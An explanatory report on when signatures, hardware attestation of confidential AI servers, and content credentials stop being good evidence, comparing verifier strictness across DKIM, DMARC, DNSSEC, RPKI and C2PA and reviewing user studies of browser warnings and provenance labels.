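A signature can become untrustworthy even if the key stays secret and the certificate is valid, because someone may find a way to break the algorithm. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), Ward Beullens showed how to work out a private key for the weakest proposed version of Rainbow, a candidate US standard for signatures that can withstand quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, did not select Rainbow, and few signed files were at risk because the algorithm had seen only marginal use.

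Model signatures use older algorithms. The project's instructions use a P-256 key as their example of a plain key, and Chrome will stop accepting that type from CAs in March 2027 because of quantum computers. Anyone who could break P-256 could work out a publisher's private key from the public one and sign anything. An old signature would then be good evidence only if a log or time-stamping authority that used a stronger algorithm had recorded it before the break. Otherwise the publisher would have to sign the model again.

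## When does a hardware attestation of a running model stop being good evidence?

A signature on a model's files doesn't show which model a company is running. Hardware attestation can help with that, because the server's chips sign a report on the software they loaded. The report is good evidence as long as the chip's signing key stays secret and the chip has its security fixes. Servers routinely lack some fixes. Chip makers grade servers on this, and customers differ in which grades they accept. Stolen keys are worse, and in 2025 researchers extracted signing keys from servers that had every fix.

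### Checking a server before sending it data

Suppose a hospital wants an AI company's model to summarise patient records, but doesn't want the AI company or the cloud provider that owns the servers to read them. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server that the processor encrypts and closes off from the provider's other software. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An NVIDIA graphics chip (GPU) does most of the model's calculations. Before sending any records, the hospital's software checks the server:

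1. It sends the server a random number, called a nonce.
2. The Intel processor signs a report containing the nonce, a measurement of the software in the virtual machine, and the versions of the processor's own security software. The report also carries a hash of the key that the virtual machine will use for its connection to the hospital.
3. The GPU signs a second report, which covers its driver and its built-in firmware.
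4. A verifier checks both signatures, follows the certificates back to Intel and NVIDIA, and checks whether either company has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the expected values. NVIDIA publishes signed lists of these for its drivers and firmware, and calls them golden measurements. The AI company or an outside reviewer has to supply the value for the virtual machine.
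6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the records so that only that virtual machine can read them, and sends them.

The nonce stops the provider from saving a good report on Monday and replaying it on Tuesday while running different software. The hospital needs reports from both the processor and the GPU, because the GPU depends on the processor to set up the protected link between them. This is why Intel (2026) says checking the GPU alone doesn't give complete protection.

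Neither report necessarily identifies the model. The GPU report covers only the GPU's driver and firmware, so the hospital learns which model is running only if the measured software in the virtual machine checks the model's hash or signature before loading it.

The AI company can use the same check to protect its weights from the cloud provider, by keeping them encrypted and giving the decryption key only to servers that pass. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the hash of the virtual machine's image to be on record before the AI company releases the production key. The template also turns off remote log-ins. Someone who could log in after launch might change the software without changing the launch measurement.

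### Intel's grades

Google reviewed Intel's TDX 1.5 and found several flaws, including one that could leak confidential memory from Intel's TDX software. When Intel fixes such a flaw, verifiers need to know which servers have the fix, so Intel publishes signed tables that grade each combination of versions. Intel defines six grades, and its standard verification library adds three results that always mean rejection.

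| Result | Meaning | What Intel's library does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | The server has the latest fixes and no known advisory applies | Passes it |
| Software hardening needed | The server has the fixes, but the software in the virtual machine must protect itself against a remaining flaw | Leaves the decision to the verifier's owner |
| Configuration needed | The server has the fixes, but a hardware setting leaves a flaw open | Leaves the decision to the verifier's owner |
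| Configuration and software hardening needed | Both of the above | Leaves the decision to the verifier's owner |
| Out of date | The server lacks recent fixes | Leaves the decision to the verifier's owner |
| Out of date, configuration needed | The server lacks recent fixes and has a risky setting | Leaves the decision to the verifier's owner |
| Revoked, invalid signature or unspecified | Intel has withdrawn trust, the signature doesn't match, or the check failed | Rejects it, with no exceptions |

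A server can get a status in the middle of the table for ordinary reasons. On some processors, leaving hyper-threading on (a feature that lets one core run two tasks at once) is enough to get "configuration needed". "Software hardening needed" is harder to judge, because Intel's data can't show whether the software has the protections. The verifier's owner has to determine that from the software itself.

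A verifier that rejects machines marked "out of date" also rejects reports signed with any key stolen through the old flaw, even if nobody noticed the theft. The processor derives its signing key partly from its current versions, so installing a fix gives it a new key. A thief who stole the key before the fix can still sign reports, but only as an unpatched machine, so a verifier that accepts out-of-date machines will accept the thief's reports too.

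Intel's library is easy to misuse. The function that checks a report returns "success" when it can evaluate the report, and returns the grade separately. A program that checks only for "success" would accept an out-of-date server. The library also flags expired status data without failing the call. If the hospital's software ignored the flag and took its status data from the provider, the provider could keep supplying an old table in which the server still counted as up to date. Intel's strict rule is to use a trusted clock and accept a server only if the call succeeds, nothing has expired and the grade is "up to date". For verifiers with no trusted clock, Intel suggests comparing the status table's number with that of a known recent table.

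If the library needs status data and can't fetch it, the call fails (a hard-fail). A verifier with a saved copy of the data can continue.

AMD doesn't publish a scale like this. Its reports contain version numbers, and the verifier's owner sets the lowest ones to accept.

### A year to install a fix

By default, Intel's service doesn't mark a server as out of date until 12 months after Intel announces the fix the server lacks. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, this delay applies to verifiers that request "standard" data or don't specify. Those that request "early" data get the new grades on the day of the announcement.

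| Round of fixes | "Early" grades | "Standard" grades |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Intel delays the change to "out of date" because an immediate change could cut off a large share of a service's users, whose machines have not been updated yet. Some fixes need new firmware from the computer's manufacturer and a restart. After major flaws in SGX, Intel's older system for protecting part of a program, manufacturers took 37 to 329 days to release the firmware.

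Verifiers can also write their own grace period. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, applies new grades at once, but its documentation includes a sample policy that accepts an out-of-date server if its version is less than seven months old. According to a comment in the sample code, the server must be both up to date and within the seven months. The code and the explanation above it require only one of the two, so a company that relied on the comment would think its policy was much stricter than it is.

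Here is how three verifiers would treat a TDX server that has every fix up to August 2025, lacks the February 2026 fix, and has no other problems.

| Verifier | 1 March 2026 | 5 December 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early data, accepts only "up to date" | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Early data, with the seven-month policy | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Standard data, accepts only "up to date" | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

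The verifier in the bottom row misses a flaw that has been public for almost ten months, even though it accepts only the best grade. That delay is far longer than the 24-hour deadline for web CAs, but the comparison is a little unfair to Intel, because a flaw doesn't mean that anyone has exploited it on a particular server. Still, a hospital that never chose a setting has unknowingly accepted a year of exposure.

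Early data can be too strict. Under Intel's early grades for round 19 in 2025, some machines needed a firmware update when a simpler update should have been enough. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a post on Intel's forum, Scott_R_Intel called this "over-enforcing" and blamed an implementation oversight. A machine can also fail because of its age alone. Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing life, Intel stops looking for flaws in it, and Intel's newest data no longer gives it any positive result.

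### NVIDIA's certificates and golden measurements

NVIDIA doesn't grade GPUs in this way. *GPU Claims* lists a certificate's possible statuses as valid, expired, invalid or revoked. If NVIDIA has only put the certificate on hold, the result carries a warning. When the verifier queries NVIDIA's OCSP service, it includes a nonce and checks that the answer contains it, so an attacker can't reuse an old "good" answer the way a web attacker could.

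A C2PA validator can carry on after an "unknown" answer, but NVIDIA's online verification service returns an error code and no results. It does the same if it can't reach the OCSP service or download the golden measurements. If NVIDIA has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells the user to stop using the device or software and replace it. If NVIDIA has revoked the certificate behind a driver's golden measurements, the guide tells the user to switch to another version of the driver.

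In a sample result that Intel published, the certificates for NVIDIA's golden measurements expire in October and December 2027, so owners eventually have to move to newer software. The GPU's own certificate doesn't expire until 31 December 9999, so if someone steals the GPU's key, limiting the damage depends on NVIDIA finding out and revoking the certificate.

A measurement can fail to match without any tampering. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes what the chip measures. Older drivers didn't recognise the change, so these genuine GPUs failed attestation with the same kind of mismatch error that altered software would cause. NVIDIA told owners to upgrade the driver and offered an advisory to show their security teams. After such a failure, the hospital should still not send its records until someone has worked out the cause.

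### Services that accepted vulnerable machines

*SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes what happened when deployed services accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date. One was PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a computer and used SGX to keep the discs' decryption keys from the person watching. Its maker, CyberLink, couldn't realistically expect customers to install firmware updates to watch a film, so the program also worked on machines without the latest fixes. The researchers ran it on an outdated machine and extracted the machine's attestation keys.

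The attestation worked as designed in this case. The machine's grade was available, and PowerDVD's rules accepted the machine. CyberLink had the same incentive to be lenient as a browser maker in 2011, since customers blame the player when a film won't play.

The site also warns users of Secret Network, a blockchain that hides transaction details, that their past transactions may be exposed. Revoking a web certificate at least stops further impersonation. But if data that people shared because they trusted an attestation later becomes readable, revocation can't make it secret again.

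Other verifiers set different limits. For example, the code of Oasis, another blockchain platform, accepts both "up to date" and "software hardening needed". None of these examples is an AI service, and they use SGX, which is older than TDX. But both technologies have the same grades and leave verifiers the same choice of what to accept.

### Keys taken from fully updated servers

Three attacks published in 2025 required physical access to the server, but the server didn't have to be outdated. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4, an older kind of memory. *TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and elsewhere, worked on the newer DDR5, so it affected Intel TDX and the latest version of AMD SEV-SNP.

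The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported in October that the researchers had extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines with the best grade. They also showed that someone with these keys could run AI software with no protection and still pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because the processor's report is what ties the GPU to a protected virtual machine.

According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD both published advisories in response. Hacken, a security firm, reports the vendors' position as being that their products are not meant to resist this kind of attack. That fairly describes what the companies promised, but it leaves the hospital's records exposed to the cloud provider's staff, who have physical access to the servers and are among the people the hospital wanted to keep out. The attestation still protects the records from an administrator who works through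 software, or from another customer on the same server.

The risk of physical tampering depends on who holds the hardware. A large cloud provider has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, while a service that lets strangers contribute their own servers has none of these. An attestation report looks the same whether it was signed in a locked data centre or in somebody's garage. A customer could reduce the risk by accepting only processors whose identities a known provider has vouched for.

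The theft of a key would also be hard to notice. The thief could use the key to vouch for any number of fake servers, and only those servers' customers would see the reports. The reports that processors sign are not logged the way web certificates are. Intel can revoke a machine's certificate once it learns of a theft, but until then the fake servers would get the same grade as the machine whose key was stolen.

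### Why refusing is easier here

Phala, which hosts confidential applications and AI models, checks Intel attestation reports for its customers. Its service returns "verification failed" if the machine isn't genuine, its patches are out of date or Intel has revoked its certificate. If Intel's service is down, Phala's returns a server error, so an outage doesn't count as a pass.

In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the customer's device refuses to send a server any request it could decrypt unless the server passes an attestation check. When an AI request is too demanding for an iPhone to handle itself, the phone encrypts it so that only the servers it selects can read it, and it selects only servers whose attested software appears in a public log.

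Both services reject servers that they can't verify, which browser makers were mostly unwilling to do with websites. Three differences make this practical. The server is online during the check, so the verifier can repeat a failed attempt a minute later with a new nonce, whereas a five-year-old photograph can't produce a new signature. The hospital's verifier needs answers only from Intel and NVIDIA, not from hundreds of CA responders. And the hospital sends no records until the check succeeds, so an attacker who blocks the status query gets none.

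The hospital depends on Intel and NVIDIA staying online. When NVIDIA's verification service is slow or down, Intel's Trust Authority returns an error instead of a result, and the nonce may expire before the service recovers. Intel recommends that customers have their software retry, and warns that NVIDIA guarantees no level of service to those who don't send an access key. NVIDIA's tools retry a failed connection, then abort if it still fails.

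A customer can run the GPU verifier locally, but it still needs NVIDIA's golden measurements and certificate status. For networks with no internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that keeps copies of both on site. Saved copies let verification continue during an outage, but they delay news of revocations. Firefox accepts the same tradeoff with CRLite. Saved copies may also improve privacy, since NVIDIA collects the internet address and the GPU's unique identity when someone uses its online service.

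An attestation report kept as a record loses the advantages of a live check. Suppose a regulator asks the hospital in 2030 to prove which software handled its records in 2027. The signature on the saved report will still match. But by then Intel will probably grade the server's 2027 versions as out of date, and a thief may have extracted the old key and used it to sign a false report with any nonce. The hospital would need a trusted time-stamp from 2027, along with Intel's and NVIDIA's signed status data from the same week.

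## Should an invalid credential count for less than none at all?

Unlike a live server, a photograph or a downloaded model has only the signature it arrived with. If that signature doesn't match the file, should a verifier trust the file less than one that nobody signed? The designers of email, domain names and internet routing answered this question differently, depending mostly on whether the verifier has another way of knowing that a good signature should be there.

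### What a forger would do

Anyone can remove a content credential from a picture by taking a screenshot. If validators treat a broken credential as worse than a missing one, a forger will remove it this way. An honest photographer whose old editing program broke the credential may not know it is broken.

Suppose a news agency receives 10,000 honest photographs and 100 forgeries. Only 100 of the honest photographs were signed, and careless handling has broken the credentials on 20 of those. Some of the forgeries are altered copies of signed news photographs that still carry the original credentials, now broken by the alteration. If the agency starts rejecting photographs with broken credentials, it will reject the 20 honest photographs along with these forgeries.

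| Credential | Honest photographs | Forgeries before the rule | Forgeries after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken | 20 | 30 | 1 |
| None | 9,900 | 70 | 99 |

Before the rule, 30 of the 50 photographs with broken credentials are forgeries, so a broken credential is a useful clue. After it, only 1 of 21 is a forgery, and the agency rejects 20 genuine photographs to catch it. But if the agency ignores broken credentials, it loses a clue that would have pointed to 30 forgeries.

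The opposite mistake, trusting a file with a broken signature more than an unsigned one, is worse, because a forger can copy a signature from any signed file. In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras found antivirus products that made this mistake. They took five samples of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment), each of which 56 to 58 antivirus products recognised. They made two copies of each sample and pasted in signatures from other programs. These signatures didn't match the files and came from expired certificates.

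Of the products that caught the originals, 34 missed at least one of the ten copies, and three missed eight. The pasted signatures reduced the detection rate by 20.7% on average. The researchers believe antivirus products scan signed files less often to save time, and that many don't check the signature properly. Two of the companies confirmed the problem, and one planned to fix it.

Malware authors were already using the trick. Of the 325 signed malware samples in the study, 101 had a signature that didn't match the file. Windows handled these better than the antivirus products did because it showed the same warnings as for an unsigned program, though it still let the user run them.

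### Email signatures

Many mail servers sign outgoing messages using DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The server signs hashes of the message's text and some of its headers. The receiving server looks up the sender's public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and checks the signature.

Legitimate mail often fails DKIM signature checks. Word to the Wise's *You can't DKIM sign a cabbage* (2025) points out that mail servers don't promise to deliver a message unchanged, and DKIM tolerates only small differences, such as extra spaces. A mailing list that adds an unsubscribe link to the bottom of a message breaks the signature.

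*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, 2011) tells receiving servers to treat a message with only bad signatures like an unsigned one, since "signatures can fail to verify through no fault of the Signer". It also says that servers should not normally reject a message just because its signature is missing or bad. A server might do so, for example, if the sender has agreed in advance to send only signed mail.

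A valid signature still helps under these rules, because Crocker considers it reasonable to give unauthenticated mail no trust. A server may also record that it found a bad signature, which keeps the evidence without penalizing anyone.

Another system, DMARC, lets the owner of a domain such as bank.example make a similar promise to everyone at once. The owner uses a DNS record to ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that uses the domain's name but fails a check. A message passes if it has a valid DKIM signature from that domain or comes from a server the domain has approved. A message from any other server fails whether its signature is missing or broken. A forger can't remove the promise, because it isn't in the message.

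Even so, the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), forbids receivers from rejecting mail just because the domain's owner asked them to. If they have no other evidence, they must quarantine it instead. Suppose an employee of a company that asks for rejection posts to a gardening mailing list. The list adds a footer, which breaks the message's signature, so the other subscribers' mail servers reject it. The list's software may then conclude that those subscribers' addresses no longer work and remove them.

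Herr and Levine admit that few receivers follow this advice. Mailing lists have adapted by changing the sender's address, so that mail from bob@example.com might appear to come from bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The standard also advises domains whose users might post to mailing lists not to ask for rejection, because a domain can sign every message correctly but can't ensure that the signature will still be valid on arrival. A bank that only sends statements to its customers can ask for rejection more safely.

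### Domain name signatures

DNSSEC, the signature system for DNS, stops attackers from faking the address of a bank's website. The operator of each part of DNS, such as .de or example.de, can sign its records. The operator one level up publishes either a signed record that identifies the key or signed proof that no such record exists. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, checks these records from the top down.

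Arends (2005), in *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements*, defines four results:

| Result | What the resolver has found |
|---|---|
| Secure | All the signatures match |
| Insecure | Signed proof that this part of DNS doesn't use signatures |
| Bogus | A signed record that the data should have signatures, but the answer fails the check |
| Indeterminate | Nothing to show whether the data should have signatures |

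DNSSEC resolvers treat a signed domain's data as bogus whether its signature is missing or expired, so an attacker gains nothing by stripping the signature out. A message in the 2012 discussion *Issues in WGLC of dnssec-bis-updates* says, "Why the data is not available does not matter." A domain that has never adopted DNSSEC still works, because the resolver has proof that it is unsigned.

This strictness sometimes takes honest websites offline. On 5 May 2026, at about 19:30 UTC, the registry that runs Germany's .de domain began publishing incorrect signatures. The standard required any resolver that checked them, including Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1, to return an error (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026, *When DNSSEC goes wrong*). At 22:17 UTC, Cloudflare began treating .de as unsigned while still checking everything else (Patch Day Alert, *The .de outage was a TLD postmortem,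 not a patch you missed*). People whose resolvers never checked signatures, including many customers of German internet providers, could open .de sites throughout.

Two months later, a similar failure hit Albania's .al domain. Cloudflare (2026) reports that people whose resolvers checked signatures couldn't reach .al sites, which include Albanian government services, banks and media.

Cloudflare's exception for .de treated bad signatures as missing, as DKIM always does. While it lasted, 1.1.1.1 would also have accepted a forged answer for a .de site. People had to decide to make the exception, using evidence that the registry had made a mistake. If resolvers made such exceptions automatically whenever a signature failed, an attacker could turn off the protection by sending bad signatures.

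### Routing records

The networks that make up the internet tell each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. Sometimes a network announces a block that belongs to someone else, by mistake or to intercept traffic. A system called RPKI lets the holder of a block publish a signed record of which network may announce it. *BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues, 2013) is a standard that lets other networks compare each announcement with these records.

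Suppose a university publishes a record that only network 100 may announce its addresses.

- If network 100 announces them, the route is valid.
- If network 200 announces them, or a smaller block within them, the route is invalid.
- If network 200 announces other addresses that no record covers, the result is "not found".

Networks that enforce RPKI usually drop invalid routes and accept those with no record. According to an IETF document, networks can't reliably treat a route as invalid just because no record covers it, as long as only some address holders have published records. A network that dropped routes without records would lose contact with every holder who hadn't published one. A hijacker can't make a registered block look unregistered by stripping a signature, because the record isn't part of the route announcement.

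### Knowing that a signature should be there

These systems suggest that a verifier can safely treat a broken signature as worse than an ordinary missing one if three conditions hold. The verifier must be able to confirm, from a source the forger can't change, that a valid signature should be there. In that case, it must treat a missing signature as harshly as a broken one, or the forger will remove the broken one. Genuine data must also usually arrive undamaged.

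| System | How the verifier knows what to expect | Does honest data often arrive damaged? | What happens to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKIM alone | It usually doesn't | Yes | The receiver treats the message as unsigned |
| DMARC | The domain's record in DNS | Yes, after passing through mailing lists | The receiver should normally quarantine it |
| DNSSEC | A signed record one level up | Rarely | The resolver rejects it |
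| RPKI | A signed record from the holder of the addresses | Rarely | The network usually drops it |

Web browsers fit the same pattern. A browser expects a certificate when an address begins with "https", so it blocks a site with an invalid certificate, even though it may open an old "http" site that has none. An attacker can try to send the user to the "http" version, so a website can tell browsers to use only "https" from then on.

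The pattern explains why these systems differ, but it doesn't prove that strictness is worth the disruption it can cause. The .de outage met all three conditions, and Cloudflare still had to make an exception.

### Pictures

An email still has a sender's address after a forger removes its signature, so the receiver knows whose DMARC record to look up. But without its credential, a picture on social media doesn't identify the camera or newspaper it is supposed to have come from, so a validator can't tell whether to expect a credential.

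A newspaper could solve this on its own website by declaring that every photograph it has published since a certain date has a valid credential. If an intruder replaced one, a validator that checked the declaration could reject the replacement, whether its credential was broken or missing. IPTC's list of publishers' certificates isn't enough, because a publisher that can sign its pictures might not sign all of them.

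The declaration would be much less useful once a picture left the site. In *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, Goedecke notes that sending a signed image through Facebook messages removes its credential. Social media damages picture credentials much as mailing lists damage email signatures.

A watermark, a hidden signal in the picture itself, can survive a screenshot, and C2PA suggests combining watermarks with signed credentials. If a validator finds a watermark linked to a credential but the file's own credential is broken or missing, it could look up the stored original and compare the pictures. The check would be the same in either case. C2PA also suggests fingerprints, which are numbers calculated from a picture's content, but warns that matching them is probabilistic.

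*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* reports a test on 3,500 images made from 500 AI images, with different combinations of manifest and the researchers' own watermark. Some had also been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. A program that checked the manifest and watermark together classified every image correctly. Its categories don't separate a missing manifest from an invalid one, which makes sense when the watermark already shows that AI made the image.

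The perfect score shows that the two checks work together under ordinary handling, but nobody in the test tried to remove the watermark. C2PA says that people can remove some watermarks and fake others. A fake watermark could do particular harm if validators treated it as proof that a credential should be there. Someone could add an AI company's watermark to a genuine news photograph to make it look like an AI image whose credential had been removed.

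### Does everything have to be signed?

Goedecke argues that C2PA is useless for spotting AI images until nearly every camera signs its photographs and social media sites keep the credentials. Until then, anyone can remove the credential from an AI image and it will look like an ordinary photograph. He cites FotoForensics, an image-checking site, where around 600 of the 900,000 images processed each year are signed, and nearly all of those are AI-generated.

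At that rate, about 1 image in 1,500 has a credential, so a missing one means almost nothing. FotoForensics may not be typical, since people choose which images to upload there, but the true share would have to be far higher to change the conclusion. Even if 90% of honest photographs had valid credentials, rejecting every photograph without one would reject one honest photograph in ten.

DNSSEC and RPKI are useful even though many domains and networks don't take part, because the verifier can tell who does. C2PA could work the same way for a newspaper's own website, or for an agency that requires its photographers to use signing cameras. Goedecke's argument is strongest for pictures of unknown origin on social media, where many people would most like help. Even there, a valid credential can help someone show where their own picture came from.

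### Model hosting sites

AI models are easier to verify than pictures, because a hosting site lists each model under its publisher's name. If an attacker removes the signature from a doctored model, users can still see who is supposed to have published it. A site could record that a publisher has signed every model since 1 March, then block any later model listed under that name if its signature is missing or broken.

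Downloading a model should copy its files exactly, so a legitimate signature should rarely become invalid. The compressed copies that many people use are usually published under a name other than the original developer's, and the site would treat them as unsigned rather than as having an invalid signature.

The site would need to protect the record of the signing requirement, because an attacker who took over the publisher's account could otherwise switch the requirement off. DNSSEC avoids this by keeping its equivalent record in the parent zone. A hosting site could wait several days before removing a requirement and notify the publisher through a separate channel.

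A strict site could also suffer an outage like the .de one. If a publisher signed its models without trusted time-stamps, they might all fail verification on the day its certificate expired. Staff would need a way to treat that publisher's models as unsigned temporarily, after confirming with the publisher that nothing worse had happened.

### When the status service is down

A verifier that can't reach a CA's status service faces a similar choice. An attacker can hide a revocation by blocking the query, much as a forger can hide a broken credential by removing it. OCSP Must-Staple marked certificates that should arrive with a status response, so that browsers could refuse them if the response was missing.

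A receiving mail server can also wait. If it can't look up the key for a DKIM signature, the DKIM standard (Crocker) lets it ask the sending server to try again later. Under DMARC, a message whose lookups fail counts as neither a pass nor a fail, and the receiver decides what to do with it.

A C2PA validator could similarly show a photograph as "not yet checked" and ask the CA again an hour later, instead of giving it the highest grade. During an outage, genuine photographs would look unsigned for a few hours, which is much less harmful than a bank's website going offline. But some validators never contact the CA, so they would show photographs as "not yet checked" permanently.

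### C2PA's advice to readers

C2PA's July 2026 guidance tells people to be cautious about content with "missing or invalid" credentials. Grouping the two makes sense for a picture of unknown origin, for the same reason DKIM groups them. Horshack's Nikon forgery would then lose the benefit of its revoked credential, and Arizona's genuine image would count as unsigned rather than fake.

Almost every genuine picture lacks a credential, so a reader who treated pictures without one "cautiously" would be suspicious of nearly everything, and would soon stop following the advice. C2PA's explainer warns against judging a file just because it has no credential. Clearer advice would be to ignore an invalid credential and judge the picture as people did before credentials existed.

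The guidance also leaves out the case where a reader has good reason to expect a credential. It suggests that organisations put the Content Credentials icon next to AI-generated pictures on their websites and explain plainly what it means. An organisation that signs everything could also say so there, giving readers a reason to question any picture on the site that has no credential.

A broken credential may still contain useful leads for a journalist or investigator. If the manifest's signature is valid but the picture's hash doesn't match the one in the manifest, somebody changed the picture after signing or attached the manifest to a different picture. The manifest identifies the signer, who may still have the original.

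## What do people make of a warning or a failed check?

An investigator may read a whole manifest, but most people see only the icon, label or warning that a designer chose. Browser makers have recorded what millions of users did when a certificate failed, and have redesigned their warnings in response. A much smaller experiment found that an "invalid" label made people doubt genuine social media posts.

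### How often people ignored warnings

When a website's certificate fails a check, the browser usually shows a full-page warning that people can click past. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often they do. It used data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it, covering about 25 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013. Chrome users continued past 70.2% of certificate warnings, and Firefox users past 33.0%.

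People continued past only 7% to 23% of the two browsers' warnings about sites that spread malware or steal passwords. Those warnings are almost always right, whereas certificate warnings are often false alarms, because a careless site owner can cause one as easily as an attacker can.

Chrome's warning named the problem, and people reacted differently to different problems.

| Problem | Share of Chrome's certificate warnings | How often people continued |
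|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% |
| Certificate for a different address | 25.0% | 62.8% |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% |

Akhawe and Felt suggest that an expired certificate surprises people because the site used to work, whereas a site with an untrusted issuer shows the same warning at every visit. People who see a photograph online have usually never seen it before, so a failed credential wouldn't surprise them in this way.

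Part of the gap between the browsers arose because Firefox could remember a user's decision to accept a certificate, while Chrome asked every time. If someone turned back from one faulty site and visited another nine times, Firefox would record one click-through from two warnings, a rate of 50%, while Chrome would record nine from ten, or 90%. The design of the warning also mattered. When Google briefly showed Chrome users a version of Firefox's warning, the share who turned back rose from about 30% to 44%.

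### A redesign that people obeyed without understanding

In 2014 Google rewrote Chrome's certificate warning. The old one was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and covered operating systems and security credentials. The new one said "Your connection is not private" and warned that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. It had a bright blue button for leaving the site, and users had to click "Advanced" to see the link for continuing.

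In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested the text and the layout of the warnings separately. For a month they showed different versions to people using early releases of Chrome, and recorded more than 4,000 warnings for each version.

| Text | Layout | Share who turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
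| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the effect came from the layout. After Google released the grey version of the warning to everyone, the share of people who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

Most people still didn't understand the warning. In a separate survey with 7,537 responses, people had to choose which might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email, malware on their computer or a hacker reading their email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, up from 37.7% with the old text but no better than guessing. When asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website, about two-thirds of those who saw the new text chose every option, including documents on their own computer.

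A browser can protect people who don't understand its warning by steering them away from the site. Someone looking at a photograph with a failed credential has already seen the picture, so a label can only affect what they believe about it or whether they share it.

### Where the false alarms came from

Google then looked for ways to show fewer warnings. Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) studied more than 300 million certificate errors that Chrome users had volunteered to report in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*. To decide what caused each error, they checked whether Google's web crawler had met the same problem on the same site in the previous 30 days. The crawler has a correct clock and a normal connection, so if it had failed too, the site was at fault.

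More than half of the errors came from the user's own device or network. The biggest causes on Windows and Android were wrong clocks and servers that didn't send all the intermediate certificates. A laptop whose clock is several years behind will reject a valid certificate because the certificate's start date appears to be in the future. Office networks and antivirus programs that inspect secure traffic also caused errors.

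Governments ran 65% of the most-visited sites that triggered warnings. This worried Acer and colleagues because people learn to click through warnings on sites where they pay their taxes.

Chrome began to give more specific advice in its warnings. For example, text/plain's *Get Help with HTTPS problems* (2017) shows a warning about an expired certificate that asks the user to check the computer's clock. Acer and colleagues expected this and three other changes to replace about a quarter of all certificate warnings. They couldn't count real attacks, because an attacker who controls the connection can also block the error report.

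A wrong clock could also make a photograph fail if it has no trusted time-stamp, because the validator then relies on the laptop's date.

### Why Chrome removed the padlock

For years browsers also showed a padlock beside the address of any site with a secure connection. It meant that outsiders couldn't read or alter the traffic and that the site had a valid certificate for its address, so a fraudulent shop could have a padlock too.

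In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the browser's padlock icon meant. Only 11% chose connection security alone. Another 59% chose connection security along with other meanings, such as that the site was safe for entering data, and 30% didn't choose connection security.

The researchers also showed people a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with the padlock, a neutral settings icon in its place, or no icon. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with an order, compared with 53% with the settings icon and 50% with no icon. Among those who saw no icon and noticed that the padlock was missing, only 17% would have continued. They had learned to rely on the padlock, so its absence made an honest shop look suspicious.

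Google announced the padlock's removal in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). 9to5Google quotes the company as saying that secure connections had become normal and that nearly all phishing sites had them, so those sites showed the padlock too. iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* adds that the FBI had warned people in 2019 not to trust a site just because it had a padlock. Chrome replaced the padlock with a settings icon starting in version 117.

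Some people could take the Content Credentials icon to mean that a picture is true, and those who got used to it might distrust genuine pictures without it. Chrome was able to stop marking secure connections because most sites now have them, and it can warn about the exceptions. C2PA can't do the same while almost every genuine picture is unsigned.

### Labels on pictures

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested how people react to provenance records, including faulty ones. They showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed with nine images and videos. Participants used five-point scales to rate how much they trusted each one and how far they agreed with a claim about what it showed. They then rated the same posts again, this time with an icon that opened a record of who had made and edited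 the image or video.

About half of the participants saw only normal records. The others also saw some marked "incomplete", meaning someone had edited the picture in a program that didn't update the record, or "invalid", meaning someone had tampered with the record. The researchers didn't explain these words in advance, since real social media sites often don't either.

The table shows how trust changed among people who saw all three kinds of record. A post counts as honest if the claim about it was true.

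| Record | Honest posts | Deceptive posts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

Normal records helped a little. They helped most with pictures stitched together from several sources, where trust fell by about 0.7 points once people could see the editing history.

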